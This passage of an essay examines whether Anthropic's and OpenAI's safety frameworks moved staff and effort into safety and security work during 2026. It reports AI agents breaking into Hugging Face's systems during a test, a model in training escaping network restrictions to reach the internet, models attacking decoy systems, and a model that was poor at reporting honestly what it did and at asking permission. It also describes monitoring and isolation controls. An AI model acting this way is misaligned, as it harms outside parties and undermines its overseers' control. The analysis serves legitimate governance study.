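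The first argument works only if an employee is very unlikely to leak the weights. Few employees could steal them, but one of them could put them on the internet, and then a great many people would have an unfiltered model. Such a leak may be very unlikely, but Anthropic did not say how unlikely it thought it was. As for the second argument, if the danger from automated research has little to do with theft, it is unclear why Anthropic required a standard against theft at that threshold.

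Critics focused on the timing. Just after the activation, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, complained that Anthropic had quietly weakened the requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it. "Quietly" is arguable, because Anthropic published the change with a marked-up copy of the text, but it described the revision as minor and did not announce it prominently.

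Karnofsky's view that Anthropic could not have stopped sophisticated insiders in the time available supports part of this criticism. The thresholds for weapons and for automated research were the same in both versions, so Anthropic could have made the same argument about insiders in March. The difference by May was that Claude Opus 4 was almost ready.

A less damaging explanation is that people often find a rule's faults when they first have to apply it. To write their May report on the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic's staff would have had to say exactly which insiders they could stop, and they may have concluded that the footnote demanded something they had never thought necessary. Even on this account, they discovered the problem because a launch was close and solved it by changing the footnote. Anthropic probably believed its reasons for the change, but probably would not have acted on them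 that week if the stronger protection had been ready.

The policy also let Amodei and Kaplan approve a temporary measure that gave the same level of protection, such as keeping the weights on a purpose-built isolated network. If no such measure was good enough, Anthropic had to delete the weights. Isolation does little to stop insiders who work on the isolated network, so the temporary option might not have helped against them, and the company was unlikely to delete a finished model because of a footnote.

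The change is evidence against the idea that the RSP secures resources for safety work, because it eased the pressure to build stronger controls on insiders just when that pressure should have been greatest. It also suggests that the wording mattered to people at Anthropic. If nobody had expected the company to follow the policy, it could have left the footnote unchanged and released the model anyway. Instead, someone took an amendment to the board, which had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That took far less work than the year Karnofsky describes for version 3.0, so the effort needed to revise a policy seems to depend heavily on how much the company wants to change.

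### How far to trust Anthropic's account

Anthropic wrote each account of this work for a particular audience. It published the May 2024 account just before an AI summit in Seoul and ended it by encouraging other companies to adopt similar frameworks, which gave it a reason to present the RSP as useful. The October 2026 prospectus was for investors, who might worry that a cautious company will fall behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the prospectus played down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic had reasons to exaggerate the effect of its safety policies in the 2024 account and to understate it in the prospectus.

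One advantage of the prospectus as evidence is that a company can face lawsuits if it misleads investors about something important. This gives Anthropic a reason to be accurate about delays, costs and risks that affect the share price, but little reason to explain why the security team got ten more engineers in 2024.

Statements that embarrass the speaker deserve more weight. Karnofsky has a financial stake in Anthropic, yet he says that the ASL-3 work may have led the company to neglect ordinary security. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step, and that the tests in one area had not been designed to provide the safety margin the policy called for. Its staff had evidently not found the time or the methods to do everything in the first RSP, even with deadlines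 they took seriously.

Amodei, Joseph and Karnofsky all say that the policy brought more effort to safeguards, but they are not independent witnesses, because they worked at the same company and each had a part in either the policy or the training that depended on it. They also can't observe what Anthropic would have done without an RSP. For example, a safety team asked Joseph every week when ASL-3 would arrive, but the same team might have asked about some other deadline if there had been no policy.

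Outsiders can check the dates of papers and releases, attack the filters and compare two versions of a footnote, but they can't check the 8%, the officer's meetings or the reasons for a hiring decision. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to pay for an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers would check only whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. So they could confirm that staff received their quarterly updates without learning whether the updates led anyone to hire.

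Former employees could say more. In the same document, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements (contracts that forbid people to criticise a company) to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. A former employee who remembers that the security team got its engineers for purely commercial reasons therefore has some freedom to say so, although she may still have to keep budgets confidential and may own shares in the company.

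## Whether a checklist directs effort to the right work

A company that hires fifty security engineers because of a framework still has to decide what they will build. At Anthropic, the ASL-3 standard determined much of that work. A written list helps a busy company finish things, but the people who write it have to guess which things will matter, often a year or more before anyone can check.

### From a broad aim to a signed-off list

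In May 2024 Anthropic proposed a way to avoid listing every safeguard too early. It had struggled to specify safeguards in advance, or even the methods for judging them, because the field was moving so fast. Under its proposal, a policy would state the aim, sketch the likely safeguards, and set a standard of "attestation", meaning the proof the company must produce before it relies on them. For security, the aim would be to stop attackers without state backing. Staff would later draw up detailed lists of controls, disinterested experts would review them, and the board would approve them.

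The ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2 of the policy follows the first half of this plan closely. Anthropic began with the attackers it had to keep out, including criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who target many organisations. It left out state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten other groups with the resources of a state. Staff then had to work out how each attacker might reach the model weights and put controls along those routes. Anthropic named the kinds of control it expected, such as encryption, checks on suppliers' software and traps for intruders, but left the details to the security team. By the time Anthropic activated ASL-3, the team had more than 100 controls.

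Each control needs an owner and evidence that it works. For the rule that nobody may access the model weights without a colleague's approval, a hypothetical checklist might name the head of infrastructure as the owner and use a log of who opened the weights and who approved as the evidence. An auditor would then check random entries. If 2% of the entries lack a proper approval, an auditor who checks 40 has only a 55% chance of finding one. Checking about 150 raises the chance to 95%. Even then, the audit only shows whether employees followed the rule, so it could miss ways for a thief to get around it. Anthropic therefore also expected to have skilled outsiders attack its systems, which better tests whether the weights are protected from theft.

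The final steps in version 2.2 are weaker than those Anthropic proposed a year earlier. After completing the checklist, staff write a Safeguards Report arguing that the company meets the standard, but the chief executive, who also answers for the company's revenue, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it does. They share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but don't need their approval. Anthropic also promises to ask outside experts for comments, mainly to improve later assessments, and says it will "likely" ask before the decision when the stakes are high.

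### Bowman's checklist

Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, wrote the fullest public example of planning this way. In *The Checklist* (2024), he works backwards from AI that could replace a person in any job done remotely, including AI research. He calls this transformative AI and assumes that it will probably arrive this decade if it is possible. The essay draws heavily on Anthropic's internal discussions but doesn't commit the company to anything, and Bowman expected most of his colleagues to disagree with at least a few major points.

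Bowman divides the future into three chapters. The first, before transformative AI, has 19 goals. The second, when such AI exists but is not yet far more capable than people, has six. The third, when AI is broadly superhuman, has none, because he thinks a company that hasn't solved the main safety problems by then is unlikely to recover from a major error. A company that followed this plan would put most of its safety staff on dangers that did not yet exist.

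Many of the first chapter's goals are technical, such as building outside safeguards strong enough to stop a model from doing serious harm even if it tries. Others would involve finance staff, lawyers or policy teams. Bowman wanted Anthropic to prepare so that it could survive the cost of a pause, to help governments protect critical infrastructure from cyber attacks, and to start a small programme on the welfare of AI systems.

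His first goal is to stay close to the frontier of AI development, within the RSP's constraints, and he calls this perhaps the top priority of the first chapter. A commenter objected that he had not explained why safety work needs to be near the frontier, or why the benefits are worth the danger. Once a list of safety goals includes keeping up with rivals, managers can also justify a great deal of ordinary product research as safety work.

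Bowman also ties the goals to levels of capability. The table gives some of them.

| Point reached | What Bowman wanted ready by then |
|---|---|
| Models that need ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 security, and strong tests for the abilities that would call for ASL-4 |
| Early transformative AI, at ASL-4 | Security against all but the most sophisticated state attacks, and strong tests for the abilities that would call for ASL-5 |
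| Broadly superhuman AI, at ASL-5 | Security against the most advanced states' top-priority attacks, and a complete solution to the core problems of controlling such AI |

The tests run one level ahead because a good test takes many attempts to design and the next level's safeguards could take a long time to build. Bowman admits that people will find such tests premature while they are working on them. A manager with a launch next month would probably agree, so the work has to be on the checklist to get done.

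He proposes that Anthropic keep a few draft safety cases and use them to choose between research projects. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in particular circumstances. Staff would draft cases for situations the company might face later, look for gaps, and prioritize research likely to fill them. A researcher whose project fits none of the drafts would have to explain why it deserves people and computing power.

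Bowman warned that if the RSP was too detailed too early, Anthropic might misjudge which work was important and commit itself to "needless costly busywork". But he also wanted the RSP to pass what he called the LeCun Test, after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who dismisses many worries about AI risk. If another developer adopted the RSP and put someone who thinks the risks are mostly nonsense in charge of it, the developer should still behave safely, or at least fail in a way everyone can see.

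These two wishes conflict because a sceptic will do only what the text spells out. Bowman hoped trusted outside organisations could resolve the conflict by judging safety cases, so the policy wouldn't need to specify every control. He considered the lack of such organisations the most urgent safety problem Anthropic could not directly address.

### The right item at the wrong time

In the comments under Bowman's essay, Ryan Greenblatt agreed that security belonged on the list but thought Bowman had scheduled it too late. Greenblatt compared the ASL-4 goal to RAND's SL4, which would withstand a state's routine attacks but not its top-priority ones. He wanted at least SL5 by the time AI made the people who improve AI software more than five times as productive, which he expected to happen well before AI became broadly superhuman.

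Greenblatt's worry can be read as one about timing. A company might have models that greatly speed up AI research before it has the security to keep a determined state from stealing them. Bowman predicted that the weights of transformative AI would be among the most sought-after resources in history. He put ASL-5 security in the second chapter, ahead of superhuman AI, so the gap might be short. Even a short gap could be enough, though, because a state would need to steal the weights only once.

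Bowman chose this order because he thought ASL-4 was roughly the most that Anthropic could do without heavily interfering with its research and products. Greenblatt accepted that SL5 would be expensive. He wrote that disconnecting the systems from the internet would be simple in principle, but the company could then no longer sell access to its models online. He thought a competent company could still do it with a big effort, and he expected commercial use to shrink at that stage anyway. They disagreed about how much business a company should give up, and that choice is easy to miss when it appears only as an item's position on a list.

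Others have also linked automated research to stronger security. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker suggested that a developer might need security against states if its AI could automate AI research and the developer couldn't rule out further dangerous abilities. A commenter on *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, a discussion page on LessWrong, thought the ASL-3 security standard was defensible for the weapons threshold but too weak for the automated-research threshold.

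Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required at least ASL-4 security at the higher threshold for automated research. Version 3.0 dropped that requirement, so the company had no self-imposed deadline for such security when it declared in November 2026 that it had met its automated-research threshold.

### Limits on outbound data

Karnofsky says the ASL-3 security work came to focus on a handful of measures, above all egress bandwidth controls, Anthropic's term for limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. These limits help because stealing the weights means moving an enormous file out of the company's network.

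Suppose the file is one terabyte. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy it in about 13 minutes, and the company might notice only afterwards. If the company limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, the theft takes more than eleven days. At a tenth of that rate it takes nearly four months, which gives the security team far longer to notice and block the traffic. These figures are invented, and a real company has to let a lot of legitimate data out. When it activated ASL-3, Anthropic described its controls as preliminary and expected to tighten the limits over time.

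There was a good argument for putting limits on outbound data first. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that low enough limits would make theft very difficult even for an attacker who had already broken into much of the company's network, so they can make up for mistakes in many of the other controls. Anthropic also had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which it said had improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Many of the other controls were established practice at security-conscious companies, so Anthropic might well have adopted them without the RSP. An ordinary security audit would have been less likely to lead it to limit outbound data to protect model weights.

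Karnofsky thinks the limits were "a pretty good bet", though he sees room for debate. He is more concerned that Anthropic focused on the weights and the limits and underinvested in the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that help against all sorts of attack. He gives no figures for what the company left undone. He also thinks the ASL-3 push led Anthropic to build up its security capacity more aggressively, which he considers good. The RSP may therefore have led the company to put more people into security but assign some of them to less useful work.

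Outbound limits do little to protect anything small. A password or a customer's contract can leave the network in a second, even under the strict limits in the example. Bowman pointed out that an important research finding may fit into a few sentences, which departing employees will remember. The limits also don't stop an intruder from tampering with a model inside the network. A company that measured its security mainly by how long the weights would take to copy could miss all these problems.

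Anthropic aimed its jailbreak filters at a narrow class of weapons requests because that was the danger its standard described. Karnofsky asks whether it is better for a model to be very hard to jailbreak on a few topics or moderately hard on many. Nobody has published an estimate that would settle this, and the RSP had in effect committed Anthropic to the first option before the filters existed.

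Anthropic's later decisions suggest that it, too, saw a need for more work on ordinary security. In 2026 it planned to study how its work would change under extreme security, with isolated networks and guarded buildings. The first phase was due on 15 May, but on 5 May Anthropic postponed it to 30 September so that the people involved could work on "Leveling up across the board", a goal that covers general security improvements. It expected this to make its systems safer than the original plan would. The change shows an advantage of goals that a company can reschedule, since moving those people would have been much harder if a launch had depended on the study. It doesn't prove that ASL-3 caused the backlog, because a company growing this fast would probably have one anyway.

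### Following the words of a requirement

A team can complete every item on a checklist without making a system much safer. Karnofsky thinks this is most likely when the people doing the work find a requirement unreasonable, because they then try hard to satisfy its wording and lose interest in its purpose. Some wording in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would have allowed this. Its audit requirement was to "develop plans" to audit the company's security programme and share the findings with management. A company could meet the literal wording on audits with a well-written plan and never hire an auditor.

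A checklist may be misdirecting effort if staff spend more time discussing what a sentence covers than which attack they are trying to stop. Another warning sign is a change to the wording just before a deadline, like the insider footnote eight days before ASL-3 took effect. The clearest sign is that outside attackers can still steal the weights after the company has met every requirement on the checklist.

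The usual remedy is to judge the work by whether it achieves its aim. Anthropic has moved in this direction with reports that argue from evidence. Its first Risk Report, in February 2026, assessed how much catastrophic risk its systems posed in several categories, instead of certifying that they met a standard. Someone then has to judge the argument, which takes more expertise than checking a list. Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as a good argument also applies here.

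Two results from October 2026 show how much depends on that judgement. Anthropic had promised a prototype of "provable inference", a way to confirm that an answer came from a particular set of weights and not from a secretly altered model. It built one, then renamed the project "inference verification" because it had decided that other methods could serve the same purpose. By then it was signing all of its internal model traffic, which had already exposed one rare, harmless fault. The decision to follow the aim instead of the original wording looks sensible.

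The study of extreme security is a less clear case. Its description included physical security, but staff focused on other work instead. They built test environments to measure how much the precautions would reduce productivity, and listed the controls the company would need. Anthropic marked the project complete because it had "broadly achieved the substantive components". The missing part may have been unimportant, but an outsider can't easily check that, though they might have been able to check whether the company tested guards and locked rooms.

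### Finishing what is easy to verify

People like to finish things, and managers like to report finished work. A goal with a clear test therefore tends to get done before one that requires difficult judgement, even if the second is more important. This can happen even in a company where everyone follows the spirit of the policy, if people start with the items they know how to complete.

Anthropic's goal for Claude's constitution included both kinds of item. The company promised to keep the public version current, which anyone can verify by comparing dates. It also promised to check a sample of its training data against the constitution, and to thoroughly test its arguments that Claude was aligned, meaning that it would reliably behave as intended. That testing would involve looking for faults in models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned.

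On 19 October 2026, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal. It had kept the public constitution current, and evidence from inside the models had become an important part of its assessments. But it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely running the check on training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. While it considers new alignment goals, it promises at least to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version, which is the easiest part to verify.

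Dropping a check that adds nothing is often right because it frees people for better work, but it's hard to know that a check adds nothing. If reviewers find no problems in 1,000 randomly chosen items, up to about 0.3% of all items could still have one. Anthropic didn't give its sample size when it announced the decision, so readers can't tell how much reassurance to take from it.

An outsider can notice this failure by comparing the goals a company finishes with those it postpones, narrows or retires. A long list of completed goals is less impressive if the hard ones keep ending up in the second group. Anthropic deserves credit for keeping the original wording of its old goals online, which makes this comparison possible.

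Bowman's draft safety cases are one remedy, because they make staff ask what a piece of evidence is for before they collect it. Staff would then replace easy tests that support no important argument with harder ones that do. Updating the drafts as the company learns more takes a lot of senior researchers' time, and the drafts may still be wrong about which evidence will matter. Because the drafts are internal, outsiders would see only the resulting research.

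### Turning safety researchers into compliance staff

The people who care most about safety often end up doing the work that a safety framework creates, and Karnofsky worries that this takes them away from their most important projects. For a model that needed full testing, version 2.2 called for a report on its capabilities, ideally within about a month. If the model then required ASL-3, staff had to write a separate report on each standard, and the company had to approve the safeguards again at least once a year. If 40 researchers each spend one day a week on such documents, the documents take up the equivalent of eight full-time researchers. That may be a good use of their time, since Karnofsky found that writing the ASL-3 report exposed weaknesses, but not if the reports change nothing.

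The best evidence would be a record of how safety researchers spend their weeks, especially around a launch. If their own projects stop whenever a report is due, and nobody can name a decision that the last report changed, the framework is probably displacing more safety work than it adds. Outsiders rarely see such records but can sometimes see the consequences. Anthropic's 2024 decision to run full evaluations less often was a response to this kind of pressure on researchers' time.

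A company can hire specialists to take over the paperwork. In 2024 Anthropic was looking for a Risk Manager to design its system of independent checks and was considering an internal audit function. Bowman describes three lines of defence, an arrangement common in other industries: research and security teams do the work, separate teams question it, and the board makes an independent judgement at the end. The separate teams cost money, but he thought their main difficulty would be staying close enough to the daily work to understand it without becoming too involved to judge it fairly. Specialists also save researchers less time than the company hoped if researchers have to explain every page to them.

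An easier remedy is to stop setting formal goals where they no longer help. In March 2026 Anthropic finished its report on data retention, which was supposed to lead to either a new public goal or an announcement that there wouldn't be one. In May it chose not to set one. It had begun a major project to improve retention practices for certain future models, and thought its other internal processes would put enough pressure on the staff doing the work. The decision spared those staff another public deadline, but left outsiders without a date by which to expect results. It gives the sceptics some support, since Anthropic itself expected the work to get done without a published goal.

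## Whether the pressure needs a real threat of delay

When Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause in February 2026, it was betting that public goals could bring people and money to safety work without a threat to stop work. OpenAI kept a rule that could halt work on a dangerous model and applied it in August to a new model called Astra. The two companies relied on different kinds of pressure in the same year, but both found that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. A company that has just caused a break-in will probably put more people on security with or without a framework.

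### The Roadmap's first eight months

Anthropic set its first Roadmap goals on 19 February 2026. By its 19 October update, it had published 12 goals, counting the two projects that grew out of the first goal as separate goals.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| Write a report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March, with no follow-up goal |
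| Finish the first phase of a study of extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then counted as met without the physical security |
| Publish policy proposals for the industry | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as met on 8 July, replaced by two new goals in October |
| Build a prototype of provable inference | 30 September 2026 | Met, under a broader definition |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
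| Propose how governments can support embedded outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Open |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as the bug bounty participants | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |
| Investigate cyber attacks by users automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Keep and analyse central records of AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | Open |
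| Complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added in October |

Anthropic has closed seven goals. It counts six as achieved, one as retired and none as missed, although two of the six depended on a generous reading of the original wording. It announced the first two successes, both easy, on 2 April.

The jailbreak goal is better evidence that a team can do difficult research on time without a threat to stop a product. Anthropic had been only moderately confident of reaching the goal, and no launch depended on it, but the company finished almost three months early. Its automated system needed 24 to 48 hours to match or beat contestants who had weeks or months. Extra effort may explain only part of the early finish, because a system like this probably became easier to build as Claude improved.

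Anthropic did worse on the constitution goal. It had been only moderately confident about using evidence from inside the models, but it managed to do so. It fell short on testing its alignment arguments, which seems to belong to the part it had been highly confident about, so the problem looks more like one of priorities than of difficulty. If a launch had depended on those tests, someone would have had to finish them or argue that the company could do without them. Instead, Anthropic retired the goal, and the only visible consequence was a paragraph in its log.

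Anthropic had already loosened another part of the same goal in July. It had originally promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal change. Under the new wording, the 90 days begin when Anthropic deploys a model trained on the changed text. Anthropic called this a clarification, and it may well have been one, but the new wording also gave the company more time.

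The study of extreme security is the best support for Karnofsky's argument. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but it kept the goal. By October it had begun putting the necessary controls into production and planned to run some of its models in isolated environments soon. Setting a smaller task with a date seems to have revived the kind of work that had stalled under the old ASL-4 requirements. The break-ins that summer may also have changed minds.

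The Roadmap provides less evidence that goals bring new people into safety work. When Anthropic postponed the study in favour of general security improvements, it only moved effort from one Roadmap goal to another. The goals most likely to take staff from other departments, such as the central records and the long list of security improvements, are still open.

Another weakness of calendar dates is that they stay fixed however fast the models improve. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic plans to have the central records and several other measures in place for models at the automated-research threshold. It had thought AI might do the work of whole research teams as soon as early 2027, and expected to finish most of its goals by then. On 10 November 2026 it declared that it had met the threshold, seven weeks before the records were due and almost eight months before the security improvements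 were. Under a launch requirement, the unfinished work would have become urgent that day.

The declaration also activated the two narrow promises to delay that Anthropic retained in version 3.0. Neither puts much pressure on a security team, because both depend on what rivals can do, and the team can't plan its hiring around that.

### How a threshold held back Astra

OpenAI still had the kind of requirement that Anthropic gave up. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before the company can release a model at the High level. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, so a finding of Critical can interrupt training as well as sales.

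A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many important, well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. These included isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection for the model's weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra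 model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity.

OpenAI acted before it was certain, as Anthropic had with ASL-3. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and had experts study how the model attacked a well-defended browser and operating system. It did not publish a firm conclusion until 1 September, when *Path to Astra* (2026) made Astra the first OpenAI model placed at Critical. A rule that required certainty would have had no effect for most of August.

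OpenAI resumed work in stages. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, explains that each project had to move to systems that met the new standard, and that safety and alignment research went first. For its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, OpenAI also required evidence from smaller runs that its safeguards worked and that the model behaved as intended. It restarted the large run on 28 August but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

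Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that staff were "unable to proceed with their workloads" until the training runs met the requirements. A researcher who can't run her experiment has a good reason to help the security team, or at least to stop opposing it. Nick Joseph described the same incentive at Anthropic in 2024.

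OpenAI did not say in its posts how many people it moved. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026, in TIME) reported that the company had shifted resources towards safety, and OpenAI itself wrote of substantial engineering work, "great cost" and delays to its research. The one figure it gave for computing power was that monitoring its models took roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. That is close to the 23.7% that Anthropic's early jailbreak filters added.

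The delay could easily have cost more than the staff needed to avoid it. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) put OpenAI's revenue in August at about $40 billion a year, or $3.3 billion a month. If holding Astra back for a month lost 2% of a month's revenue, an invented figure, OpenAI would lose about $67 million. That would pay for more than 130 engineers for a year at the $500,000 salary assumed in the staffing example. OpenAI never said when it would otherwise have released Astra.

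A company that knew this in advance should have prepared, but OpenAI had not prepared enough, which is a problem for the launch-requirement argument. The rule about Critical models was at least 16 months old, yet before that summer OpenAI had monitored only the uses of its models that it considered most risky, and many of its research systems failed the new standard. It took an actual delay to produce the safeguards, because the threat of one had not produced them in time.

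Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI had little warning. It released its first model treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and six months later it could not rule out Critical. Six months is a short time to recruit specialists and rebuild research systems. To be ready, a company would have had to start while its models were still below High, when anyone asking for the money would have had little evidence of the need except a forecast.

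OpenAI also decided for itself when it had done enough to meet the requirement, and no outside body had to agree. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests in tests with jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first, and released the model in September. Even without an outside check, the company lost several weeks of work on an important product because of the rule, which is more than traders in Habryka's prediction market expected of Anthropic's policy.

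### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, weeks before the Astra finding, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from working in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed the rest case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

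OpenAI has explained the two-week pause in slightly different ways. On 18 August it presented the pause as part of its response to both the break-in and the evidence about Astra. On 1 September it wrote only that the pause followed the break-in and gave it time to strengthen its training systems. Neither post says when the pause started, so readers can't tell whether it began before the Astra finding. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports the company's position that its new safeguards were not solely a response to the break-in.

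The monitoring rules help separate the two causes. OpenAI's system checks a model's internal activity, written reasoning and tool use for signs of trouble, and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. Staff who receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to show that it is false, and otherwise they should stop the activity. OpenAI required this for reinforcement learning and tests with tools on every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When it made the Astra finding, it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. So the threshold added to a monitoring programme that OpenAI was already expanding after the break-in, and OpenAI would probably have spent much of the 20% without the threshold.

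The break-in also shaped the tests Astra had to pass, and the framework gave OpenAI a reason to run them before release. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the break-in and added decoys, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

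### More pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI halted other work that summer and autumn without citing a capability threshold. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes how a model built for long tasks took unwanted actions during limited use by staff. The existing tests had not covered these failures. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests and monitoring based on what had gone wrong, and then restored some access.

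On 20 September, a model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that the halt lasted 11 days. OpenAI had spent part of August strengthening this kind of isolation after an earlier incident, but that work was not enough to prevent this one.

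About a week later, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor at being honest about what it had done and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. The company said the cancellation was separate from the training halt. Chief executive Sam Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model.

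If Altman is right, OpenAI might have cancelled the release without any safety policy. OpenAI also gave up fairly little, because Astra was less than a month old and the company hoped to use the same underlying model for later versions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, instead gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model to meet its safety standards. Both descriptions can be true, but a safety team can't count on both reasons supporting the same decision next time.

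OpenAI has been turning some of these responses into standing requirements. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases in some form and required safety reviews before a model could move from research to staff use and from staff use to release. It acknowledged that these requirements slowed its releases.

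OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework to cover training and deployment together, and in late September it was still working on a framework for the new practices. It had apparently not published the rewrite by 18 November. Until it does, some of the strictest requirements are set out in blog posts and internal rules, which are even easier to change than a framework. The rewrite could also weaken the rule that stopped work on Astra. OpenAI presents the rewrite as an extension, but Anthropic's insider footnote is a reason to compare the old and new wording.

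Changes among OpenAI's safety staff are harder to interpret. The Financial Times reported that the company had dissolved its Preparedness team in July and moved its senior members to other teams. OpenAI told ETV Bharat that it had not disbanded the team, and that the leaders of its work on cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026) also treats the matter as disputed in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Even if the newspaper was right, the framework delayed a major model within weeks of the reorganisation, so an outsider judging by the organisation chart would have underestimated the framework's influence.

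### Anthropic's 150 engineers

Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. In an August 2026 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. If the company had around 5,000 employees, that is 3% of its staff, and at $500,000 a year each, these engineers would cost $75 million a year. Some of their work may have little to do with catastrophic risk, since reliability and privacy are ordinary concerns at any large software company.

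Advocates of safety frameworks hope for transfers like this one, because the engineers came from product teams and not from another safety project. No rule required Anthropic to make the transfer before its next launch, which counts against the idea that only a threat of delay can take staff from product work. But the transfer isn't a clear success for the Roadmap. Improving security in many areas was a Roadmap goal by May, yet the large transfer followed the break-ins. Anthropic mentions neither the transfer nor the break-ins in its log of changes to the Roadmap.

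The Roadmap may still have made the transfer more useful. A company that suddenly has 150 more engineers needs work to give them, and Anthropic had a list of security improvements ready. Whether it used the list this way isn't public. If it did, a budget request or team plans from August would show the new engineers assigned to items already on the list.

Anthropic's next big change was the November staff transfer and training delay, which Amodei attributed to a higher standard rather than a security incident. He announced it less than three weeks after Anthropic declared that it had met its automated-research threshold. The threshold may have influenced him, but the RSP did not require him to wait.

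Anthropic delayed a model after giving up its general promise to do so. For staffing, though, an unannounced delay is much less useful than a known requirement. A manager can't tell her executives in March to hire ten engineers to avoid a delay that the chief executive will decide on in November. Under the old RSP, she could have argued that the engineers were needed to meet a known requirement and avoid a delay. If the company starts hiring only after a delay is announced, the new engineers might arrive at about the time it ends.

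### The reasons the companies gave

The table sorts the changes by the companies' own explanations. For the 150 engineers, it relies on the order of events.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Change | Framework, incident or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Anthropic | Moved effort from the extreme-security study to general security | Framework: both were Roadmap goals |
| July | OpenAI | Suspended staff access to a long-running model | Incident |
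| July or August | OpenAI | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Both in the August account, incident in the September one |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Paused Astra work that fell below the new security standard | Framework |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Held back its largest planned run | Both |
| August | Anthropic | Moved about 150 product engineers | Incident |
| September | OpenAI | Stopped training and testing its most capable models | Incident |
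| September | OpenAI | Cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | Neither: poor results in alignment tests |
| November | Anthropic | Moved over 100 more employees and delayed training | Neither: a higher standard |

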